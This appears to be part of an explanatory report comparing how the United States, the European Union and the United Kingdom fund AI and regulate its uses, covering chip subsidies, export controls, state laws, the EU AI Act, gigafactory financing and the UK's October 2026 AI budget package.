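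The administration argues in its defence that AI will let scientists achieve more with each dollar. A White House report released with the announcement calls for a broader shift of federal research money towards AI-powered work, and towards individual scientists instead of universities, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. It is too early to judge the results. The science magazine Eos counted 278 Genesis awards by July 2026, the largest being $60 million over three years to help build nuclear facilities faster and more safely. A fair test would compare such projects with the research that agencies would otherwise have funded.

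### Chips, land and shares

The US government supports the AI industry mainly by funding its inputs, including through grants for chip factories. But not all of these grants support AI. The Bosch plant in California, for example, is meant to make power chips for electric vehicles.

The chip tax credit could prove as important as the grants. In 2022 Congress set it at 25 percent of a firm's investment, and in 2025 raised it to 35 percent. A company that spends $10 billion on an eligible factory that opens in 2026 can claim $3.5 billion. The credit has no overall cap, so its cost depends on how much firms build. In 2022, before the increase, congressional estimators expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years.

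The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital makes loans to firms in critical technologies. It sought $20.2 billion for 2027, up from $1.5 billion, with $20 billion of that from reconciliation. The office could lend more than its budget because a federal appropriation for loans covers their expected cost to the government, such as defaults, not the full amount lent. If officials expect to lose 10 cents on each dollar, $20 billion supports $200 billion of loans, the limit Congress has set for the office.

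Federal land and faster permits cost the Treasury little but can save a developer years. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to offer federal sites. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Private developers are to build and pay for the centres, so this support barely appears in any spending total. Faster reviews also give neighbours less time to object to noise, water use or new power lines.

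The government has also taken stakes in companies, most prominently Intel. The Pentagon wants $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund that could buy into AI hardware, quantum computing, energy and critical minerals. The fund would receive public money once and then fund itself from its returns and the sale of government assets. This request also depends on budget reconciliation. Such stakes create a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department, for example, holds Intel stock and decides which chips Intel and its competitors may export.

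### Federal rules on current uses

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan, recommends over 90 federal actions, many of them to remove obstacles to building and using AI. It also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review past investigations and orders that might burden AI firms.

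Older laws still apply to AI. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. But software more often discriminates without anyone intending it, for instance by favouring a career pattern that is less common among women. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on such unequal effects. Applicants can still sue, and in May 2025 a federal court allowed older applicants to bring a collective claim against Workday, whose screening software they say discriminates by age.

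Congress has acted on one clear harm, the publication of intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes this a crime, including when the images are realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A student whose classmate posts a fake nude of her can demand its removal without going to court. Civil liberties groups warn that the deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking complaints. The law has no procedure for users to contest the removal of images they posted, which increases that risk.

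The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Under Trump, it demanded information from seven companies in September 2025 about the effects of companion chatbots on children, but in December it cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission's approach can change with its leadership, so companies have less certainty than a detailed statute would give them.

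### State laws and the attempt to override them

States have written more specific rules, often about chatbots and about decisions on jobs, housing or credit.

| Law | In effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Enforced since July 2023 | An independent bias audit each year for certain screening tools, and notice to applicants |
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | No therapy by AI alone; licensed therapists may use it for limited support |
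| New York companion law | November 2025 | A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that they are talking to a machine |
| California companion law | January 2026 | Similar safeguards, plus reminders for minors to take breaks; injured users can sue |
| Illinois employment law | January 2026 | No discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, and notice when employers use it |

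A law may achieve little if firms can easily avoid it. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for the bias audits New York City requires and found only 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them, so outsiders cannot tell who is breaking it. Colorado passed a much broader law on high-impact decisions in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 after companies objected to the cost.

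Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December congressional leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence act. Trump then signed an order against state laws that he considered burdensome. In it he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome and withhold some broadband funds from the states concerned, and White House officials to draft a national law. The draft was to leave some state rules in place, including those on child safety.

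The order had little immediate legal effect. A president cannot repeal state laws, so they remained in force unless a court, Congress or the state itself changed them. The Justice Department set up its AI litigation task force in January 2026, and the White House published an outline of the national law it wanted in March. The threat of lawsuits or lost broadband money may discourage states from passing new laws, but this effect is hard to measure because bills that legislators decide not to write are difficult to count.

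### Controls on chip exports

The federal government regulates AI chips much more strictly than most uses of AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed slightly weaker versions that fell outside the rule, and the department tightened its limits a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a plan to control sales to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

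Trump also eased some controls on chip exports to China. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department agreed to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Critics answered that the chips would help Chinese developers catch up, which the original controls were meant to prevent.

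Chinese firms could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is harder to enforce than one on shipments, because a data centre can switch a server to a new customer in minutes and a Chinese company can rent it through a foreign subsidiary.

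### Do light federal rules keep the American lead?

The administration argues that AI firms sell the same product across the country, so fifty sets of state rules would raise their costs and slow them down while China catches up. Small firms would be hurt most, because a start-up with ten employees can't afford a lawyer for every state, as Google can. This is a good argument for uniform rules, but it doesn't show that they should be light, since a strict national law would solve the same problem.

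Opponents, including 40 state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in May 2025, answer that banning state rules without a federal replacement would leave people unprotected. Earlier state AI laws did not prevent American companies from gaining their lead, which gives opponents some support. But many of the broader state laws are too new for any harm to the industry to show.

Where neither Congress nor a state has acted, people who suffer harm must go to court, which is slow and comes too late to prevent the injury. A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A judge let most of her case proceed in 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on whether a chatbot's maker is liable for what the chatbot tells a child.

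## What does the European Union fund, and which AI uses does it regulate?

The EU has one law on AI uses for all 27 member countries, while the United States leaves most such rules to its states. The EU's AI funding is harder to follow because it comes from the EU budget, a public bank group and national governments. The best-known total, €200 billion for the InvestAI initiative, is mostly private pledges.

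### Who pays

The EU plans its budget seven years at a time, currently for 2021–2027. Horizon Europe, its research programme, funds AI in many fields, from robotics to health. Digital Europe pays for more practical things, such as sites where firms can test AI products before selling them. Both programmes also contribute to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership with national governments and industry that buys and runs supercomputers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, planned to put at least €1 billion a year into AI from the two programmes.

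Other EU programmes can pay for AI. *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for the think tank Open Future (Warso and Keseru, 2026), lists eleven programmes in all, including regional development funds and the European Defence Fund. Only Digital Europe has a separate objective for AI.

The European Investment Bank (EIB), which the member states own, raises most of its money by selling bonds and lends it out. Its sister institution, the European Investment Fund, puts money into venture capital funds, which then buy shares in start-ups. Together they plan €70 billion of financing for innovation between 2025 and 2027, but AI is only one of their priorities, so not all of this is AI funding. Their totals can also include money they only hope to raise or attract. They have committed €1.25 billion to a new fund to help technology firms expand, aim to raise €15 billion for it, and project up to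 €80 billion of investment, which would be up to 64 times their commitment.

National governments have the main responsibility for supporting AI, and France and Germany announced the largest sums, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024). France announced €1.5 billion for 2018–2022 and another €1.5 billion for 2022–2025. Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019–2025 and added €2 billion in 2020. Together they planned about €8 billion over eight years, roughly as much per year as the Commission. But adding national and EU figures can count some money twice, because governments may use EU recovery money for their own AI projects.

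### What is in the €200 billion?

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the €200 billion InvestAI initiative at a Paris summit in February 2025. Of that total, €150 billion is a pledge from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of investors and large companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The other €50 billion is the EU's "top up", which includes €20 billion for very large computing centres called AI gigafactories.

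Even the €50 billion is not all public spending. Warso and Keseru expect the gigafactory facility to rely mainly on InvestEU, a guarantee scheme in which the EU promises to cover some of a lender's losses. A guarantee might persuade a bank to lend a start-up €20 million when it would otherwise lend only €10 million. The EU can then report €20 million of investment, although it pays nothing unless the start-up defaults. The Commission and the EIB group signed a memorandum on financing gigafactories in December 2025, but it doesn't set out what each will contribute, so the split between grants, loans and guarantees is unknown.

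The private pledge is even vaguer. In 2025, a spokeswoman for the group told Communications of the ACM that investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion" but gave no details (*Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap*). By June 2026, neither the companies nor the Commission had published how they would distribute the money. The group had also asked the EU to suspend parts of its AI law for two years, and Warso and Keseru read the pledge as conditional on lighter rules. It is also doubtful that the pledge will add much new spending, since members such as Siemens and Airbus would probably have bought AI anyway.

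### The gigafactories

AI gigafactories are meant to train frontier models, which few European sites can do now. Since 2025, the plan has grown from four or five sites costing €20 billion in total to as many as seven costing about €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors the rest. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026), a critical opinion piece, explains how much of the public share is firmly committed.

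| Contribution | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Committed from the current budget |
| Member states, first phase | At least €1 billion | Pledged in part; some governments still have to approve the money |
| EU, expansion phase | €4 billion | Depends on the next EU budget |
| Member states, expansion phase | At least €4 billion | Required to match the EU's share |
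| Private investors | Over €20 billion | Expected |

The EU's firm commitment is thus about 3 percent of the headline total. It is also a promise to buy computing time, which the EU will pay for only once a gigafactory is running. The private owners must raise the money to build it. The EU may promise purchases worth up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match this. For equipment costing €4 billion:

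EU purchases: €4 billion × 0.17 = €680 million

With an equal national share: €680 million × 2 = €1.36 billion

The owners would have to recover the remaining €2.64 billion, plus the cost of buildings and power, from other customers. This arrangement protects taxpayers if a project fails before it opens, but leaves private investors with most of the risk.

Much of the computing power also depends on the second phase. The tender has two parts, one for smaller projects and one for up to three larger ones. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, a smaller project can open with as many advanced chips as Europe's best existing AI site and must later reach at least three times that number. A larger one can receive €200 million from the EU at first and €800 million later. If governments cut the next EU budget, Europe could have several useful computing centres but no gigafactory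 of the promised size.

The EU presents the programme as a way to depend less on American technology, but the chips will still come from American companies. Open Future also points out that the tender lets foreign cloud companies be large early customers, and that the services they run there may escape some of the sovereignty conditions. Bidders must plan to attract more European customers over time. Open Future's objection is serious because the operators may need the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

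### What exists by late 2026

The EU has made more progress with "AI factories", smaller sites built around public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU selected 19 between December 2024 and October 2025, and they offer free support to start-ups and small firms. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027, although EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists it among the supercomputers already deployed.

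No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the tender in "February 2026 or later" and opened it on July 30, with bids due on November 12. According to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bids for the larger projects were instead due on December 3, 2026, but those for the smaller ones are not due until February 4, 2027, because some governments need more time to approve their share. In July, EuroHPC JU planned to choose winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months. Even without further delays, the first would open around the second half of 2028.

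Nokia, Telia and three other firms plan to bid for an AI gigafactory that would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, though they have not yet chosen the Swedish location (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Spain's bid includes Telefónica and the bank Santander, but Economía Digital reported in September that it was far from meeting the EU's deadlines (*La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA*, 2026).

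### Getting firms to use AI, and the next budget

Computing centres help companies that build AI, but most European firms would only use it. The Court of Auditors reports that the EU wants 75 percent of firms to use AI by 2030, up from 8 percent in 2021. The share had reached about 20 percent by 2025. In October of that year the Commission published its Apply AI strategy, which covers public services and industries such as health care, car making and farming. The strategy encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they make important decisions, and it turns an existing network of advice centres into "experience centres" for AI. A small manufacturer could use one to try software that spots faulty parts before paying for it.

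The Commission attached about €1 billion to the strategy. Warso and Keseru object that this was hardly new, since in 2018 the Commission had already set a goal of €1 billion a year from the same programmes. The strategy's budget is therefore weak evidence of whether Europe is increasing its support. Better advice could still help, because a small firm may be able to afford a product but lack the expertise to choose one.

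A real increase would have to come from the 2028–2034 budget. In July 2025 the Commission proposed almost €2 trillion, including €175 billion for Horizon Europe and a new competitiveness fund that would absorb Digital Europe. The fund would have over €50 billion for digital technology, of which AI is a part. All member states must agree on the budget and the European Parliament must consent. They had not adopted it as of September 2026. EuroHPC JU expects most of the public money for gigafactories to come from this budget.

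### What can outsiders trace?

The amount of public information about EU funding depends on who manages the money. The Commission runs Horizon Europe and Digital Europe and publishes the recipients and amounts. National authorities run the regional funds, whose spending categories do not include AI, so a town's AI traffic project may appear only under digital services. Money that passes through the EIB group is the hardest to follow. When the EIB lends through commercial banks, it names the banks but not the firms that receive the loans. The European Investment Fund names the companies that its InvestEU-backed funds support, but not the amounts or which fund invested in which company.

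Warso and Keseru conclude that headline figures are "effectively unverifiable". They left out national budgets, so total public funding is probably even less clear. Their finding matters more as the EU moves from grants towards loans, guarantees and shares, which have the weakest public records.

The Court of Auditors had already raised some of these problems in 2024. It found that the Commission had increased AI research spending in 2018–2020 as planned, but had not attracted much more private co-financing or tracked what the research achieved. The EU's investment targets dated from 2018, and it was unclear how much each country should contribute. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the EU also spent €600 million less on AI than planned because Horizon Europe started late.

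The European Commission (2024) replied that it had offered more than €3 billion for AI in 2021 and 2022, well above its goal of €1 billion a year. It attributed this figure to a more detailed system for labelling AI in Horizon Europe projects. But the new labels cover the use of AI in every part of the programme, so they may overcount in the same way as Stanford HAI's keyword search. The figure also counts money offered in calls for proposals rather than money paid out. It therefore doesn't settle whether the auditors were right about the shortfall.

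The auditors wanted the Commission to label AI spending in the same way across the whole EU budget. According to Warso and Keseru, the Commission refused because of the cost and the burden, and the national governments backed its refusal. The Council of the EU, where those governments meet, agreed that AI projects need measurable targets, provided these don't create extra work. The Commission's objection has some merit, since officials would have to decide how much of a hospital's new computer system counts as AI. But they already make such judgements for climate spending, counting 0, 40 or 100 percent of an item as climate-related. Even a rough system like that would show whether AI funding is rising.

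### The AI Act, applied to a hiring tool

The EU's AI Act sorts AI applications into four risk tiers based on their use, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. For example, a single hiring product can contain features that belong in all four tiers.

| Feature | Tier | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews | Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use it for this purpose | February 2025 |
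| Ranks applicants or rejects some of them | High-risk | The maker and the employer must both meet detailed duties | December 2027 |
| Answers applicants' questions in a chat window | Transparency | Applicants must know that they are talking to a machine | August 2026 |
| Finds a free hour for an interview | The rest | No specific duties | – |

The ban on emotion recognition at work has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but these would rarely cover hiring. Breaking a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for breaches of the duties for high-risk systems is €15 million or 3 percent.

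The maker of the ranking feature has most of the duties. It must examine the training data for bias and try to correct it. For example, software trained on ten years of a company's hiring decisions may learn to rank men higher if most of the people hired were men. The maker must also write technical documentation and design the software to keep records and to let a person understand and overrule a ranking. Before selling the product, the maker must declare that the product meets the rules and register it in an EU database. No outside body has to check that declaration for hiring tools, which keeps costs down but relies heavily on the maker's honesty.

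The employer must also follow the maker's instructions, have a trained person oversee the tool, and tell applicants it is using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask what part the tool played in the decision. This goes further than New York City's hiring law.

The boundaries between the tiers are not always clear. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format can fall outside the high-risk tier, because it performs a narrow task and doesn't influence the choice of applicant. A program that scores each applicant's personality is high-risk, because the Act always puts the profiling of people in these areas in that tier. Other tools are harder to classify, such as software that only highlights keywords for a recruiter. The Commission's guidelines on how to classify such tools were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

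### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were supposed to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, education and credit, now have until December 2, 2027, as National Law Review explains. AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, has until August 2, 2028.

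Companies had argued that they could not comply in time because the technical standards were late, and the unfinished guidelines support that argument. But the delay leaves applicants with less protection. An applicant rejected by a ranking tool in early 2027 can still rely on discrimination law and on data protection law, which restricts important decisions made entirely by machines, but it is much harder to prove what went wrong without the records the AI Act requires. The delay also exempts more tools, because the Act largely exempts those already on the market when its duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly.

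The Omnibus also tightened the law by banning AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, from December 2, 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists this among the Act's new prohibited practices. The EU ban aims to stop people from creating such images, while the American Take It Down Act deals with their publication. The two could work well together, since an app's maker may be in a country that neither can reach.

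Another change could make it easier to test hiring tools for racial bias. Such tests require data on applicants' race, which data protection law normally restricts. The Omnibus widens the legal basis for using this data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the Act, but firms no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a specific level of AI knowledge. Abreu Advogados, another law firm, notes that they must still promote it.

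### Do rules or scarce capital explain Europe's lag?

Europe produced three notable AI models in 2024, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China, according to Stanford HAI figures in Communications of the ACM. Regulation is one explanation. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, described regulatory burdens as an obstacle to European competitiveness. The AI Champions made a similar case when they asked for a pause in the AI Act. There is also direct evidence that EU rules affect which products reach Europe. Apple brought its main AI features to European iPhones about six months after their American launch and blamed EU competition law for the delay.

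The timing makes it hard to blame the AI Act for most of the investment gap. The Court of Auditors found that private AI investment in the EU had been lower than in the United States and China since 2015, six years before the Commission proposed the Act. The Act's high-risk duties still don't apply. Companies may have invested less because they expected strict rules, but private AI investment in Europe grew by 60 percent between 2023 and 2024, while legislators were finishing the Act. American investment grew by about 51 percent, from a much higher base.

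The evidence for scarce capital is stronger. American companies attracted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in 2024. Britain, which the AI Act doesn't bind, attracted $4.5 billion, or about 4 percent as much, although its economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's. Light rules were not enough to close Britain's gap with America. Draghi's report also called for an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year across the European economy, so it supports both explanations.

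But money may be scarce partly because there are too few customers. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs a London firm that tracks AI in banking, told Communications of the ACM that big American banks began to focus on AI in 2016 and that European organisations were only now starting to think the same way. She also saw a shortage of people who can turn AI into working products. The gigafactory tender also suggests that demand is weak, since it does not rely on European demand alone to fill the machines. If weak demand is the main problem, cheaper capital could fund computing centres that European firms don't use.

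The AI Champions asked for a two-year pause, and makers of stand-alone high-risk systems got sixteen months under the Omnibus. This is a modest test of whether regulation held back the €150 billion. If it did, some of that money should now begin to appear in named projects.

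## What does the United Kingdom fund, and which AI uses does it regulate?

The UK left the EU before the AI Act existed and has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply existing rules to AI, and Parliament has added a few new offences. Most public money for AI comes from central government, which makes it easier to track than EU funding. However, ministers often announce it alongside much larger private pledges.

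### The main commitments

The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the plan £2 billion, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, has its own AI budget.

| Commitment | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
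| AI Opportunities Action Plan | To 2029, or 2030 for capital spending | £2 billion | Allocated |
| Sovereign AI Unit (part of the £2 billion) | Same | Up to £500 million | Allocated; unit set up in November 2025 |
| AI Security Institute (part of the £2 billion) | Same | £240 million | Allocated |
| UKRI's AI research | 2026–2030 | £1.6 billion | Planned |
| New AI lines in the October 2026 Budget | Mostly unstated | £685 million | Announced |

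Adding these two figures together could count the same money twice, because UKRI also helps pay for the public supercomputers promised in the Action Plan.

The plan's main promise on compute is a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for free. The largest so far is Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. In 2024 the new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised but, it said, never budgeted for, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. A year later it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

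The Sovereign AI Unit invests in British AI companies. The UK government calls it a £500 million venture fund, but the Spending Review offered "up to" that amount. DSIT, then the science and technology department, reported setting it up in November 2025.

Departments also buy AI. The law firm CMS's *UK government AI spending* (2025) puts DSIT's AI contracts at £1.5 billion, or about $2 billion, which is more than Stanford HAI's search found for the whole country over twelve years. But DSIT's figure includes a Met Office supercomputer for weather and climate forecasting. Such machines mostly run physics simulations, so much of this contract is for general computing. The Department for Transport has a £259 million AI contract for Transport for London.

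The UK government announced £42 million for AI Exemplars, a programme of AI projects in public services, but a budget memorandum to Parliament shows £40.5 million. The difference comes from the formula that gives Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland their share of new spending.

### Growth zones and private pledges

The government offers data-centre developers quicker planning decisions and help connecting to the electricity grid in AI growth zones. There were five zones by January 2026, when the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report credited them with "unlocking billions of pounds of private investment". Very little of the money is public and, as with federal data-centre sites in the United States, the government's help barely appears in any budget.

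American technology companies made the largest pledges, totalling £31 billion, during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. This is private money and does not count as government spending. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of it over four years, eleven times the budget of the Action Plan. About half of Microsoft's pledge was for running its British operations. The company also needs data centres near its British customers, so it would probably have built some of them without government help.

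### Sorting the October package by aim

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI funding on October 24, 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents it as a way both to guard against AI's risks and to help British firms. The government gave no total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added the named lines and got £621 million. They can be sorted by aim:

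| Aim | What the money is for | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £100 million for an AI laboratory to detect biological threats; £65 million for tracking pathogens and developing medical countermeasures | £165 million | 27% |
| Cyber defence | £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in critical systems; £60 million for a National Cyber Shield | £130 million | 21% |
| Testing advanced AI | AI Security Institute | £120 million | 19% |
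| British AI firms and chips | £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund; £60 million for buying research and development; £18 million for a chip-design academy; £15 million for a prize | £153 million | 25% |
| Local projects | Partnerships with mayoral authorities | £30 million | 5% |
| Economic research | AI Economics Institute, over three years | £23 million | 4% |

The first three rows, which fund security, total £415 million, or about two thirds of the package. Ministers had a recent reason for this emphasis. The Next Web's *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (2026) reports that software flaws had taken government websites across Europe offline the week before, and that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the British public sector.

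Some of this spending could be classified differently. The Cyber Shield includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies, which is also industrial policy, and the £65 million for pathogens may pay for much ordinary laboratory work. Security remains the largest aim even with both adjustments. Moving the £25 million to the row for British firms lowers security's share to 63 percent, and also leaving the £65 million out of the package lowers it to 58 percent.

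The table leaves out £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, because that funding has no end date. Three years of it would add £30 million and raise the total to £651 million. Research on the economy and jobs, including the Economics Institute, would then make up 8 percent of the package.

The new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million of support from OpenAI and Anthropic, in the form of computing, model credits and technical help rather than cash. If the companies value the credits at customer prices, the support costs them less than its stated value. Including it in the total would make the package look about a third larger.

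### What the Budget confirmed

The Budget on October 28 left the amounts for the main funding lines unchanged. City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists two additions: £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI agents that escape their controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities.

Named lines: £621 million + £40 million + £24 million = £685 million

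Security lines: £415 million + £40 million + £24 million = £479 million

City AM gives the total as more than £700 million. Counting three years of funding for research on jobs would bring the named budget lines to £715 million, which may explain the difference. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) instead reports £500 million in the Budget for testing AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. The closest match is the £479 million for security, but only if biosecurity is included, which the statement does not mention.

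HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) promises that every measure is fully funded. Parliament still has to approve each department's spending, but a government with a majority can normally count on that, unlike an American president. The timing is less certain because most of the budget lines have no stated period. For example, the AI Security Institute's £120 million would add £30 million a year if spent over four years, or £60 million a year if spent over two.

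### One medical tool, several regulators

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators cover AI in their work, but none is dedicated to it. In 2023 the government gave them five principles to apply, including safety, transparency and fairness, but did not write these into law. In practice, a company's duties depend on what its product does and who uses it.

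Software that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays, for example, counts as a medical device, so the medicines regulator, the MHRA, decides how its maker must show that it is safe and can take it off the market. The data protection regulator oversees how the maker and the hospital use patients' records. In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects the hospital. If the software misses more tumours in women than in men, equality law may also apply.

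The National Health Service may not use the software widely even when companies have permission to sell it. In 2023 NICE, which advises the health service on what is worth buying, found too little evidence to recommend such tools for routine use on chest X-rays and called for more research.

Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and its diagnostic software, trained on images from older machines, starts to miss tumours. The software's maker must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and the hospital must be able to show that its care was safe. A patient whose cancer was missed can sue the hospital for negligence, but would have to prove what went wrong. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists the difficulty of finding the cause of a harm and uncertainty about who is liable among the problems with the present system.

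The rules fit less well when a product depends on a general-purpose model. Some hospitals use AI to help junior doctors write discharge summaries. If an American company updates the language model behind such a tool and the summaries begin to leave out allergies, the hospital and the tool's maker are responsible for patients' safety. But British law, unlike EU law, does not require developers to give technical information to the businesses that build on their models. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee wants to close this gap by placing duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use AI.

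### Automated decisions, chatbots and fake images

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on decisions made entirely by machines. Previously, a company could make an important decision this way only in a few situations, such as with the person's explicit consent. Since February 2026 it has been able to do so more freely if it tells the person, lets them contest the decision and has a human review it on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British employer can therefore let software reject job applicants more easily than before, while the EU is preparing to add duties for the same software. The safeguards are useful, but a rejected applicant must know enough to object.

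Under the Online Safety Act 2023, social media and search companies must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content made with AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine them up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act was written mainly for services where users share content with each other. It covers a chatbot that searches the web, but does not always cover one that only talks to a single user, even if that user is a child asking about self-harm. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

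Making a sexual image of a child is a crime in Britain whether or not the image is a photograph. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed a man for 18 years after he used AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images and sold them. Ministers have since moved to criminalise possessing or supplying software designed to make such images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison.

Adults had less protection until recently. It was a crime to share a fake intimate image without consent, but not always to make one. The Data (Use and Access) Act made it an offence in England and Wales to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to. The offence took effect in February 2026, weeks after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children on the social network X. Ofcom opened an investigation and X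 restricted Grok's image feature. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, counts this as a success in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech at Imperial College London.

### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. A witness told the UK Parliament that the government had described the planned bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. It would therefore have done little for patients or job applicants even if it had arrived on time.

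By autumn 2026 ministers doubted that they needed a bill. Narayan argued that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thinks Narayan overstated the position. Copyright owners can sue developers who train on copied material without a licence, but such training is unlikely to be a crime. The location of the training also matters. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of an image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

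Part of the promised AI law may come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from attack. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said ministers would consider using the bill for reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a clause ministers proposed that month would also, if Parliament accepts it, give them wide powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

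A separate bill still has no timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants common international safeguards first and hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to them in November 2027. The human rights committee had asked for a broad AI law, and on November 20 the government responded by stressing the role of existing regulators.

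### Flexible rules, limited powers

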